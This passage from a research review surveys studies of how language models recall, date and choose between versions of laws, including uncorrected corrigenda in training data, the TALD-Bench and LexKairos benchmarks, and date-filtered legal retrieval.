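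In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) took a third approach. They asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in accuracy. OpenAI gave July 2024 as the cutoff of its open model gpt-oss-120b, but the model's accuracy dropped for events from September 2023 onward. When asked for its cutoff, the model answered September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, and only the second was close to its stated cutoff of January 2025. It declined to answer nearly half of the questions about events between the two drops, so the first may partly reflect caution.

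A model's knowledge may also extend a few months past its stated cutoff, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). A user can't safely assume that a model has learned a law passed before its stated cutoff, or that it has learned nothing about one passed shortly after.

None of these studies measured an effective cutoff for legislation, but Pęzik and colleagues report one relevant answer. They asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. The model relied on outdated US standards and did not mention that this level had become the EU's limit in February 2024, a few months after the model's measured cutoff. This is only one answer, and the question may not have made clear which jurisdiction mattered.

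### Corrections that never reached the training text

The most direct evidence about legal text concerns official corrections (corrigenda). In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched four public training datasets for passages that official bodies or scientific journals had corrected or withdrawn.

One of the datasets was EurlexResources, the part of *MultiLegalPile* that holds EU acts. Gracia searched it for passages that had been corrected in the French, Italian or English version of an act. The search could distinguish the wrong wording from the corrected wording for 2,082 corrections, and the dataset had the wrong wording for 1,989 of them (95.5%). The dataset contains acts as first published, and Gracia found no corrigenda among some 337,000 documents.

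Many of the errors would not mislead anyone, but 46 of a random sample of 100 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a provision. Changes of scope are the most debatable, and without them the number falls to 20. In one clear case, the French text of a directive on the working hours of road transport workers originally required employers to keep records for at least one year, but the corrected text requires at least two.

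| Material | Dataset | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| EU acts | EurlexResources | 1,989 of 2,082 testable errors uncorrected (95.5%) |
| Web pages in French and Italian | FineWeb-2 | At least 124 of 1,764 errors in EU law still copied (7.0%) |
| Web pages in English | Sample of FineWeb | At least 60 of 2,321 errors in Internet standards still copied (2.6%) |
| Scientific papers | peS2o | About 12,200 retracted papers, 79% with no mention of the retraction |

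The percentages for web pages are much lower because the search covered every correction, including those to passages that few websites ever copied. Of the 124 errors in EU law, 113 were on sites outside the EU's control, where a corrigendum has no automatic effect. A further check reduced that total of 124 to about 116. The figure for Internet standards depends on which date counts as the date of correction, and under a stricter choice only 2 of the 60 errors remain. Retracted papers also continue to influence new text. In a separate random sample, 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction.

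Gracia then wrote 59 questions whose answers depended on a serious correction and put them to five models, which were given no documents. The models were Mistral 7B and four larger ones from Mistral, Meta and Alibaba. Of their 295 answers, 127 committed to either the erroneous or the corrected version, and 57 of those (45%) gave the erroneous one. The margin of error is wide, from 31% to 60%. The share was 53% for corrections of scope and 32% for the rest. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Only one of the 295 answers was an admission of not knowing, but the short prompt pushed the models to answer.

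The 45% figure is close to what guessing between the two versions would produce, so it does not show that the models learned the errors from uncorrected text. Guessing does not explain all the answers, though. On nine questions all five models gave the same version, three times the erroneous one and six times the corrected one, which would rarely happen if each were choosing at random. They may have been trained on the same text, or they may have favored the version closer to what such rules normally require. Gracia did not ask control questions about passages without corrections, which might have helped to separate these explanations.

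Gracia also tested for a direct link to the dataset, expecting a model trained on *MultiLegalPile* to prefer the erroneous wording more often than the general model it was built from. The legal model preferred that wording in 53.0% of 1,602 pairs, and the general model in 54.6%. So the study shows that corrections are missing from training text and that models sometimes give the uncorrected version, but not that the missing corrections cause the models' errors.

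In the most useful test, the five models saw both versions of each passage and had to choose the one that applied. Without labels, they chose correctly in 53% of cases, and naming the act made no difference. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second, and they chose the same version in both orders for only 44 of 236 pairs.

Gracia then labelled one passage as the original text and the other as the corrigendum, each with its date. The four larger models now chose correctly in 99–100% of cases, and Mistral 7B in 65%. The task was very easy because one label identified the correction, but the result shows that these models could use information about status when they had it, and could infer little from the wording of the rule alone. Because the labels were in the prompt, the test does not show what effect labels in training text would have.

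The study warrants some caution. A single AI model, Claude, classified the errors, wrote the questions and judged the answers. A law student checked only the legal examples, six of the answers and a few sentences. Six quality controls failed. In one, the search behind the 95.5% figure was right in only 24 of 30 test cases. Gracia changed the search rule after seeing the mistakes, and the new rule passed on 30 fresh cases. Gracia also co-founded Loxyn, which develops the measuring tool and sells to the market for business knowledge tools. In the study's favour, Gracia published the data, the failed controls and the predictions that turned out wrong.

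Gracia's percentages can't serve as an estimate of how often models mistake drafts for law, because corrections also differ from drafts. The uncorrected text was the official publication, while a draft was never law. Drafts often differ more from the final text and include words such as "proposal", so they may be easier for a model to recognise. On the other hand, a major bill attracts far more comment than a mistake in one language version.

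### How models represent when a fact holds

Models learn some connection between facts and dates. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) tested 18 models on facts that were true for a limited period. On average, the models gave a fact the highest probability when the prompt named a year within that period, and the probability fell gradually outside it. The best five models preferred the correct statement in 72–83% of comparisons. Because a legal duty can start or end overnight, a gradual decline suits it less well than it suits many other facts.

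*Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) found that certain attention heads, the model components that carry information from one part of a text to another, matter for time-specific facts. Disabling them worsened the model's answers about facts that change over time but had little effect on its other knowledge.

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, followed the process in more detail with prompts such as "In 2020, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They found that the year affects the answer in two ways:

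- In the early and middle layers of the model, information about the year reaches the internal representation of the name, which then favours the club Ronaldo played for in that year.
- From the middle layers onward, the last position before the answer also draws on the year directly. The upper layers turn this into a preference for the right club.

To test this, Niwa and colleagues blocked each connection, which made the correct answer less likely. They also copied the representation of a name from a prompt with one year into a prompt with a different year, which shifted the answer towards the one for the first year. The models used both routes for most questions. The experiment covered four fairly small models and only questions that the models already answered correctly, so it explains how a model uses a date to select an answer when the process works.

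When a question has no date, a model may favour an older fact even though it has learned the newer one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on thousands of changes of office-holder. When a model could recall the newer name, it still favoured the older one in 4–10% of cases. Adding a short date at the start of the question produced the newer name in 61–81% of those cases. Hossain and colleagues suspect that models favour older facts because those facts appear more often in the training text, as in the toy example, but they did not count how often they appear.

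*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) found the same pattern with a legal change. In July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. At least 20 of the 67 models tested had learned about the reform, but when asked about old addresses without a date, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in no more than 11% of answers. Adding a month and year to the question raised that share to as much as 100% for some models. Phan and Nguyen did not measure the training text either.

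The facts in these experiments have a start date and often an end date. A draft has no period of validity, and none of the experiments tested whether models represent a proposed rule differently from an adopted one.

Van Adrichem and colleagues found that models represent the current year in at least two ways, one that affects their answer when asked what year it is and another that affects their choice of verb tense. Stating a different year in the prompt changed the answer in 94.6% of cases but the tense in only 1.7%. A model may therefore give today's date correctly while still writing about last year as if it were the future.

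Models may also contain a signal that a fact is out of date. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of six models to find facts that had changed since the training cutoff. Given one changed and one unchanged fact, the classifier gave the changed one a higher score 80–93% of the time, depending on the model. Methods based on the model's confidence or consistency scored close to chance, at 49–56%.

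A model can't have read about a change that happened after its training text ended, so the classifier probably detects signs that a fact is likely to change. It did, however, outperform a baseline built on how often such facts change. The test covered heads of government, coaches, company chairs and owners. Laws change for different reasons and on different timetables, so the signal may be weaker for them.

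## Which version models choose from memory

Suppose someone guaranteed a debt in 2016. In 2021 China's new Civil Code replaced the statutes that governed guarantees, and in 2023 the dispute reached a court. To say which law applies, a model that answers closed-book needs three abilities:

- *Recognising a version.* Given the text of a rule, it can tell whether the text comes from the old statute or from the Code.
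- *Knowing when a version was in force.* It knows that the Code took effect at the start of 2021 and that the old statutes applied until then.
- *Choosing the governing version.* It notices that the guarantee dates from 2016, so the old law usually decides the case.

In tests on Chinese law, models recognised versions well, dated them unevenly and chose between them badly. Every text in these tests was law at some point, so the tests don't cover drafts, where a model must also work out whether the text was ever law.

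### Recognising and dating a version

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, gave nine models 50 questions, each of which showed one provision and asked whether it came from the Civil Code or from the statute the Code replaced. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, three sizes of Qwen3 and LegalOne-8B, a small model trained for legal work. They answered 88–100% of the questions correctly. The test was fairly easy, since guessing would give 50% and the researchers had picked provisions that changed substantially. For example, the old Succession Law let the descendants of a dead child inherit in that child's place, and the Code extended this to the children of a dead brother or sister.

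Dating a version is harder. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the name of a Chinese law and a date, and asked which version was in force on that date. In a separate task, they asked yes-or-no questions about whether a named version was in force on a given date. Five of the models have an optional *thinking mode*, in which they write out their reasoning before answering.

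| Model | Naming the version | Naming, with thinking | Checking the status | Checking, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60.0% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.5% | 60.6% | 64.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.6% | 57.7% | 60.8% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.0% | 37.4% | 49.2% | 78.9% |
| LegalOne-8B | 24.6% | 47.1% | 54.8% | 86.9% |

Without thinking, models did not do much better than guessing on the status checks. With thinking, the three strongest models in the table got more than 90% right. Thinking probably helps because a model can recall when the version took effect and when the next one replaced it, then compare both dates with the date in the question. Naming a version depends more on recalling an exact label, such as "2009 Amendment", and thinking does not help much if the model never learned the label.

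The naming scores probably understate what the models know. In about 85% of the errors, the model named the right law but got the version label wrong. When GPT-5.4 made this mistake with thinking off, it left the label out about 60% of the time. The instructions explained that a title without a label means the original version, so those answers were wrong as written, but the model may have made some of these errors because it didn't follow the naming rule, not because it didn't know the law. With thinking on, GPT-5.4 left out fewer labels but invented more, and its score hardly changed.

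For *CLAW*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 424 versions of all 306 Chinese national statutes and tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The best model, Doubao-1.5-Pro, found the right article number 58.8% of the time when given a provision's wording and the version it came from. When asked for the wording itself, even leading models often gave repealed or invented provisions. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 recited a much older text when asked for part of Article 43 of the Civil Procedure Law as it stood in June 2017.

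Xu and colleagues did not count repealed provisions separately from invented ones, so their study doesn't show how common version errors were. They also scored refusals as failures. OpenAI's o1 came last partly because it often declined to answer, which is much safer than reciting a repealed rule.

### Choosing the version that governs a case

Most legal benchmarks can't detect when a model uses the wrong version of a law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 benchmarks and found that 44 cite statutes in their answer keys, but only nine fully record which version they cite. A benchmark that checks only the article number gives full marks to a model that used the wrong version of the article. Answer keys also go out of date. After two years, 2.3% of the citations in part of the team's earlier Thai benchmark no longer matched the law. One of these concerned the minimum age for marriage,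 so a model that gave the current rule could lose marks.

Scores on TALD-Bench, the main benchmark that Huang and colleagues built, depend on the version a model uses. Akarajaradwong and colleagues include TALD-Bench in their list of 53 benchmarks, so their conclusion that none of the 53 grades a model on the version seems too strong.

TALD-Bench consists of 51,956 civil judgments that Chinese courts issued between 2022 and 2024. In half of them the judges cited the old statutes, and in the other half the Civil Code. The models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and had to name the provisions that apply. The score for each case is

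(provisions that the model and the court both selected, in the same version) ÷ (all provisions that either of them selected)

Suppose the court relied on three provisions of the old Contract Law. A model cites two of them correctly, gives the Civil Code's version of the third and adds one irrelevant provision. Two of its four citations match the court's, so it scores 0.5. A model that identifies all three rules but cites them all from the Civil Code scores zero.

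Huang and colleagues drew 100 cases from each half, repeated this with four different samples and averaged the results. The table shows each model at a high reasoning setting, where it has one. The last column gives the score when the instructions included a short reminder about dates.

| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
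| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without the reminder, all nine models scored above 0.70 when the Code governed and below 0.25 when the old law did. Depending on the model, 69–94% of errors were cases of applying the Code where the old law governed, and at most 14% were the reverse.

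The models had most of the abilities they needed to do better. They could recognise the versions, and all of them scored above 80% on 16 further questions about when the Code applies to earlier events, although each question had only two options. In the *LexKairos* tests, GPT-5.4 also put the events of a case in the right order 98% of the time. Their main failure was not using these abilities when a case called for them and the question did not mention versions.

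There are reasons to be careful with the exact figures:

- The correct answer is whatever the judge cited. Two of the researchers checked about 1% of the judgments, but only to see whether the software had extracted the text accurately. China's rules let the Code govern some earlier events, for example where the old law had no provision, so some judges' choices may be debatable.
- A model that cites both versions of a law gets no credit for it. A careful lawyer might well name the old provision and add its current equivalent.
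- The researchers chose to make the two halves equal. The scores therefore don't show how often a model would use the wrong version in ordinary legal work, where most questions may concern current law.

None of this is likely to explain the whole gap, because both halves were scored the same way and the models did well on one of them.

Newer models do better but have the same weakness. Huang and colleagues also tested the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families, without the reminder. GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort had the best score on old-law cases, 0.41, but scored 0.68 on new-law cases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored at most 0.32 on old-law cases. Part of the improvement may come from citing old law more readily, whichever version applies. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.12 on old-law cases and 0.79 on new-law cases, so reasoning raised its old-law score but lowered its new-law score.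 Huang and colleagues' published tests include no later generation, and the latest models tested in *LexKairos* are GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### Why a reminder helped more than extra reasoning

Longer reasoning made almost no difference to several models' scores on old-law cases. From the lowest effort setting to the highest, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 0.01 and 0.03, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed between 0.13 and 0.15. GPT-5.4 improved from 0.02 to 0.24, while Qwen3-30B fell from 0.29 in its ordinary version to 0.02 in its thinking version. Qwen3-30B is one of the smallest of the nine models, but its 0.29 was the best old-law score any of them achieved without a reminder.

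General reasoning ability did not predict the result either. Huang and colleagues compared the models' old-law scores with their published scores on three benchmarks of scientific, academic and programming problems. The rank correlations were between 0.15 and 0.19, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation.

The reminder was to pay attention to when events happened and whether a law applies retroactively, meaning to events before it took effect. It raised the scores of all nine models in the table, most of them by a lot, even though it did not include the legal rule or specify which version to use. The correlations with the three benchmarks also rose, to between 0.47 and 0.70. With a longer hint that also explained the rule and its exceptions, the thinking version of Qwen3-80B reached 0.51, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 0.16.

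The reminder did little for most models that weren't reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 0.01 to 0.03 without thinking and from 0.09 to 0.39 with it. This suggests that the reminder and reasoning work together. By default, a model seems to assume that the Code applies and to reason about which of its articles fit the facts, so more reasoning only makes it apply the wrong law more carefully. Once the instructions raise the question of dates, the model can reason about which law applies.

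Huang and colleagues looked for signs of this in four models they ran on their own computers. Wherever a model wrote about legal versions, they measured how widely it spread its probability over possible next words. Either hint widened the spread, as one would expect if the models were less settled on the Code, but a wider spread doesn't prove that the models considered more alternatives. For Qwen3-235B, the longer hint widened the spread more than the short one did without improving the score.

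The larger gap is that the researchers tested the hints only on old-law cases. A reminder about retroactivity could make a model cite old law more often, even where the Code governs. Until someone tests the same hints on new-law cases, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better judgment.

A Korean test supports the idea that reasoning helps when the prompt mentions the change in the law. In *CALRK-Bench*, Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026) described a court decision and a later change in the law, then asked which of four combinations of offence and trial dates would lead to the same outcome. Guessing would give 25%. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 got 60% right when the decision followed the new rule and only 5% when it followed the old one. At the next level of reasoning, these scores rose to 75% and 43%. Gemini 3 Flash went from 20% to 72% on the old-rule questions.

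A score of 5% is far below chance, so GPT-5 was systematically choosing dates that fall under the new rule, not guessing. The prompt described the change, so the model did not have to remember it, and memory alone can't explain the bias toward new law. The test is small, though, with 100 questions built from 54 decisions.

### Old law or new law?

Models also repeat outdated facts. Phan and Nguyen's models, for example, kept giving Vietnam's old provinces after the 2025 merger. This seems to contradict the results above, but both patterns occur, and which one appears depends largely on whether the change came before or after the training cutoff.

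If a law changes after the training cutoff, the training data contains only the old version, so the model gives that one. If the law changed years before the cutoff, the data contains both versions, and much of the recent text treats the new one as simply the law. The Civil Code had been in force for several years when developers released the models in TALD-Bench. In German law, *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) found that models applied replaced rules after recent amendments and also applied current rules to earlier events.

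The design of the tests also exaggerates the contrast. A model tested only on amendments it has never seen can only err by picking an older version, while one tested only on events under an old law will mostly err by picking a newer one. Either kind of study will therefore find a "bias" in the direction its questions allow. TALD-Bench is more informative because it includes both kinds of case, and the errors there were clearly lopsided.

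In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test the cutoff explanation more directly. They asked models to recite articles of Chinese criminal and procedural law as they stood at 13 points between 2000 and 2025. If the explanation is right, accuracy should peak near the cutoff and fall on both sides, and it did. All the models recited the 2021–2022 versions best and did worse on earlier and later ones.

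Fan and colleagues describe 2021–2022 as close to the models' training cutoff. That is doubtful for some models in their study, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out in 2025. If those models have the same peak, it probably marks their effective cutoff rather than the end of their training text. The score measures overlap in wording, so a model can score fairly well by reciting a neighbouring version that differs by a few words.

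Studies of US case law suggest the same. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) reported that models' legal knowledge may peak several years behind current doctrine and may be poor for very old cases that still matter. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) also found that models did worse on historical cases than on modern ones. But these studies tested how well models handle cases from different periods, not how they choose between two versions of a rule.

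The cutoff only partly explains which version a model gives. Most of the models that knew about the Vietnamese merger still tended to give the old provinces, probably because the change was so recent that far more pages had the old names. If so, models favor the version with more text supporting it, and the cutoff matters because it limits how much text the new version can have. The results so far fit this explanation, but none of these studies counted the pages. The drop in Qwen3-30B's score suggests that training models to reason may also strengthen their preference for new law, though Huang and colleagues note that nobody has tested this directly.

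An Indian study appears to contradict the cutoff explanation. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, Meta AI and Perplexity on 60 contract cases. Ten depended on a 2018 amendment that made it easier to force someone to carry out a contract. The amendment was about seven years old, so by the cutoff explanation the models should have favoured it, but accuracy on those ten cases fell to 70% for ChatGPT, 60% for Perplexity and 50% for Meta AI. John and colleagues suggest that the many older judgments outweighed the new rule.

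Their data do little to support this idea. On ten cases about damages and contract terms, which did not involve the amendment, the three systems scored 80%, 70% and 60%, so each differed from the next by one case. Neither of the two errors the paper describes in detail is clearly a case of applying pre-2018 law. In one, Meta AI missed that India's Supreme Court had withdrawn a 2022 ruling on the amendment. In the other, Perplexity invented a seven-day notice period where the amended law requires 30 days. Perplexity also searches the web, so its answers don't show what a model remembers. Ten cases are too few to establish the idea, though it may still be right for areas where courts have written about an old rule for a century.

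The French tax study can't answer the question either. Cymbler and colleagues report that models answered only 3.0% of questions about earlier law correctly from memory, but they had first removed every question that any of the models could answer. They make a more useful point about scoring, which is that an AI grader may share the preference for current law and accept a wrong figure because it matches the grader's own memory. They therefore had software check each answer for the exact article number and value.

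If the amount of training text determines which version a model gives, the typical error about the EU AI Act will change over time. Today, a model may give the old date for stand-alone high-risk systems, 2 August 2026. By 2030, models will probably have been trained on far more text about the new date, 2 December 2027. If a court then needs to know which deadline a company faced in June 2026, a model may give the later date, although it was not yet law that month.

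## Does looking up the law solve the problem?

If a program finds the text that governed in June 2026 and puts it in front of the model, it should no longer matter which version the model remembers best. The argument that retrieval solves the problem rests on four premises:

- The collection contains the governing version.
- The search uses the date that matters.
- The search returns the governing version and not a near-copy from another year.
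- The model follows that text even when it remembers something else.

All four conditions have to hold at once. If each held in 95% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 81%. In experiments, retrieval works well when researchers supply a complete set of dated versions and ask questions that state a date. Web search and databases of current law do much worse on questions about past events.

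### The tenant's email

Prior and colleagues tested the whole process on German law. In one of their questions, a landlord gives a tenant notice on 10 February 2025. The tenant can't find another home and objects by email ten days later. The landlord rejects the objection because it is not a signed letter. The landlord would have been right until the end of 2024, because section 574b of the German Civil Code required a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, the section has required only "text form", which includes email. A model that knows only the old version will tell the tenant that his objection is invalid.

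Gemini 3 Pro wrote 697 questions of this kind from old and new versions of six German statutes, and two senior law students and a lawyer accepted 312 of them. Of these, 115 concern law that changed after 1 November 2024, too late to appear in the training text of the two models that answered the questions. The other 197 concern earlier events to which an older version of the law applies, and 84 of these require several provisions to answer. One is about a police officer who ordered a blood test from a driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. That was unlawful then, but a change in August 2017 made such orders lawful.

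The models answered closed-book, with web search and with two kinds of date-filtered retrieval, which works as follows:

1. A simple pattern match picks the date out of the question.
2. The model names the statute that applies.
3. The program discards every version that was not in force on that date.
4. The program selects the sections closest in meaning to the question, or the model picks them from the statute's table of contents.
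5. The model answers with the full text of those sections in front of it.

A second model graded the answers, and its marks agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample. The table shows how often the outcome was fully correct, and its figures for date-filtered retrieval are from the closest-in-meaning method.

| Model | Questions | Closed-book | Web search | Date-filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
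| ChatGPT-5.1 | Law changed after the cutoff | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Law changed after the cutoff | 24% | 63% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older law, one provision | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older law, one provision | 35% | 64% | 79% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Older law, one provision | 37% | 40% | 50% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older law, several provisions | 43% | 39% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older law, several provisions | 26% | 64% | 74% |
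| DeepSeek v3.2 | Older law, several provisions | 27% | 30% | 39% |

Picking from the table of contents gave similar results, though it did better on the questions with several provisions.

The 40% for ChatGPT-5.1 overstates how well it remembered the law, because many of the questions have yes-or-no answers and guessing would get about half of those right. None of its 115 closed-book answers earned full marks for legal reasoning, and their average mark was about 0.2 out of 1. With web search, 3% earned full marks, and with date-filtered retrieval, about 50% did. Even with the right version available, about half of the answers had some flaw in their reasoning, although far more than half reached the right result.

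The models usually answered even when they had no legal texts to rely on. Their instructions were to use only the legal texts provided and to reply with a set sentence if these were not sufficient. In the closed-book test they received none, so they could have refused all 115 questions. ChatGPT-5.1 refused none and Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22.

On the 84 questions with several provisions, ChatGPT-5.2 refused to answer 3 closed-book and 20 with date-filtered retrieval. The table counts these refusals as wrong, but some may have been sensible if the search had missed a section that the model needed.

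Web search helped the two Claude models a lot and the others little or not at all. DeepSeek could not search the web itself, so the researchers gave it extracts from Google results, which may explain its small gain. Web search was also much weaker on older law. When Prior and colleagues split the questions about earlier events at October 2014, models with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher (out of 1) on the more recent ones. No other setting showed a significant difference. Prior and colleagues attribute the gap to search engines favouring newer pages. Older text may also be rarer on the web, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

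### When the collection has only current law

Many legal databases let a program search the law as it stands today. Cymbler and colleagues tested AI models on questions about the law in earlier years. For their benchmark, FiscalQA Pro, they downloaded the history of the French tax codes from the government's database, which included 32,436 versions of 8,076 articles. The article on tax-exempt income alone has 94 versions. Eleven models answered 209 questions about the exact rate or amount that applied on a given date.

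| What the models received | Correct article and value |
|---|---|
| No documents | 3.0% |
| The right article in its current version | 2.7% |
| The right article in the version for that date | 99.1% |
| Five articles found by a search, in the versions for that date | 98.3% |

Much of the jump from 2.7% to 98.3% comes from how the questions were selected, so it doesn't measure how badly current-law databases perform in practice. Cymbler and colleagues dropped every question that any model answered correctly from memory in one of four attempts, which pushed the closed-book score towards zero. They also dropped questions whose answer still appeared in the current article. For 208 of the 209 remaining questions, the current text did not contain the correct value, so a model could succeed only by remembering it or working it out. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the low scores mainly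 as a check that the test works as designed. In ordinary tax work, many amounts will not have changed, and a current database will give the right answer for those.

The 98.3% is more informative, since nothing in the selection guaranteed it. All eleven models scored above 95%, including fairly old ones such as Mistral Large 2407. But conditions were favourable, because every question stated its date, 84% contained the article number, and the answer was a number the model could copy. The German questions required models to draw a legal conclusion from a set of facts, and no model got more than 87% of the outcomes right. Finding the right version therefore seems almost enough to look up an amount, but not to decide a case.

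The French retrieval system is also proprietary. Outsiders can check its published answers but can't rerun the search.

A database of current law can also contain expired rules. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested AI research tools on the unemployment insurance laws of US states. Michigan's code still sets out how the state calculated weekly benefits for benefit years that began before October 2000, and Indiana's still includes a method for claims filed before July 2012. STARA, a research tool built at Stanford, found both provisions and mentioned their time limits, but still counted them as methods the states use. The question had not specified whether expired rules should count. Both provisions are still in the official codes, so a program that checks only whether a text is in the current code will not exclude them.

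### Searches without dates

A complete collection of laws is of little use if the search ignores the date. Fan and colleagues tested *search agents*, models that plan and run searches over several steps, on Chinese legal questions. On two test sets, of 896 and 768 questions, many of which mentioned a year, existing agents wrote between 97 and 227 queries that included a date.

The researchers then trained an agent to do better. They gave a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, web search and a collection of 16 major statutes in all their historical versions, with start and end dates for each article. During training, the agent received rewards for correct final answers to questions from different periods, but not for putting dates in its queries. It learned to include dates anyway because dated queries led to more correct answers. It wrote 502 dated queries on one test set and 537 on the other.

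In one example, an inheritance dispute from 2001–2004 depended on whether an audio-recorded will could override a notarised one. The agent searched the web and found that the Civil Code of 2021 had changed the priority of notarised wills. It then queried the statute collection, which returned the old Inheritance Law based on the dates of the case. Under that law, the notarised will prevailed. Other systems applied the Civil Code and reached the opposite result.

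The trained agent's clear advantage over DeepSeek-V3.2 was in reciting an article as it stood in a given year, where it scored 97 out of 100 and DeepSeek scored 63. But the agent could copy the article from its collection, while DeepSeek answered from memory. On the other six tasks in the same test set, the agent averaged 49 and DeepSeek 48. The untrained Qwen model, without search, averaged 33, so the training and tools brought a small model level with a much larger one on those tasks.

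### Why a search mixes up versions

Most retrieval programs search by meaning. They turn each passage into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Two versions of an article of a law that differ in one amount have almost the same embedding, and including a year in the question makes little difference to the ranking.

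In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) give an example from software manuals, which have the same problem. They asked for the default value of a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library, but the setting was only added in version 2.1. The search ranked the page for version 2.0 last of seven because the pages for later versions all discussed the setting.

The researchers also tested retrieval on 355 dated versions of five British Acts of Parliament, using 547 questions. Ordinary retrieval led to correct answers for 21–26% of the questions, depending on the model. The researchers' own system, which first identifies the document and version a question concerns and then searches only there, led to correct answers for 68–75%. The researchers deliberately overrepresented tasks that depend on versions, such as listing the versions of an Act or finding when a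 rule changed, so ordinary retrieval would probably do better on everyday questions. An AI model wrote the questions, and no legal practitioner reviewed them.

Most of the system's benefit came from its simplest part, a filter on version labels. In a test on software manuals, a plain filter scored 85.5%, compared with 86.1% for the system, which stores versions in a *graph*, a network of linked records. Prior and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped substantially when they removed the date filter from their German system, though they give no figure.

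Adding the changes between versions to the graph raised the score on the manuals to 94.4%. The gain came from questions that need more than one version to answer, such as when a feature first appeared. The 2015 version of an Act shows that a rule existed in 2015, but not whether it began that year or decades earlier.

de Martim (2025), in *Graph RAG for Legal Norms*, designed a graph for Brazilian law that treats an article as one lasting item with a series of dated texts attached. de Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, explains what such a system must handle:

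- To reconstruct the text for a past date, the program has to apply a chain of amendments.
- Each version needs both its date of entry into force and its application date.
- A court can strike down or suspend a rule without changing its text, as happened to the US overtime thresholds of 2024. The record of the rule should show this.
- A later law can override an earlier one without mentioning it. Here the program should ask for a human decision and not guess.
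- A clause may make no sense without the opening words of its article, so the program has to return them together.

The last point also matters for Article 113 of the AI Act, which puts the dates for high-risk systems in a separate exception. De Martim's two papers specify such a graph carefully, but neither includes a scored test, so they provide no evidence of how well it performs.

A search can also go wrong after it has found the right text. Many programs use a language model to rank the results by relevance, a step called *reranking*. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether dates influence this step. They added invented publication dates to 100 ranked passages per query, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the bottom one, and left the text itself unchanged.

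All seven models moved passages with newer dates up the list. On average, the top ten results became between 0.8 and 4.8 years newer, depending on the model and the set of queries. This is a modest shift, since neighbouring passages were one year apart, but one passage moved 95 places. In a separate test with pairs of equally relevant passages, giving the rejected passage a newer date reversed the models' choice in up to 25% of cases.

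The passages came from the general web and the models were fairly old (the newest from OpenAI was GPT-4o), so the size of the effect may not carry over to law or to current systems. A preference for new pages often helps with questions about today's rules, but it hurts when the question concerns an earlier year or when the newest page is a commentary on a bill. Website owners can also exploit this preference by changing the "last updated" date on an old page.

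### When the text contradicts the model's memory

The French results suggest that models follow the text they receive. When given the right version of the right article, they produced the correct value 99.1% of the time. But this is a weak test of whether the text overrides what a model has memorized, because the researchers chose obscure amounts that the models had not memorized.

One reported example uses a well-known figure, the French corporate tax rate for 2018. The model answered 25%, the current rate, both without any legal text and with the current article. With the 2018 article, it correctly answered 33⅓%. In the similar Thai social security case from *NitiBench+*, the same model rejected the sister's claim when it read the old text and accepted it when it read the current one. Both examples support the premise, but each is a single case.

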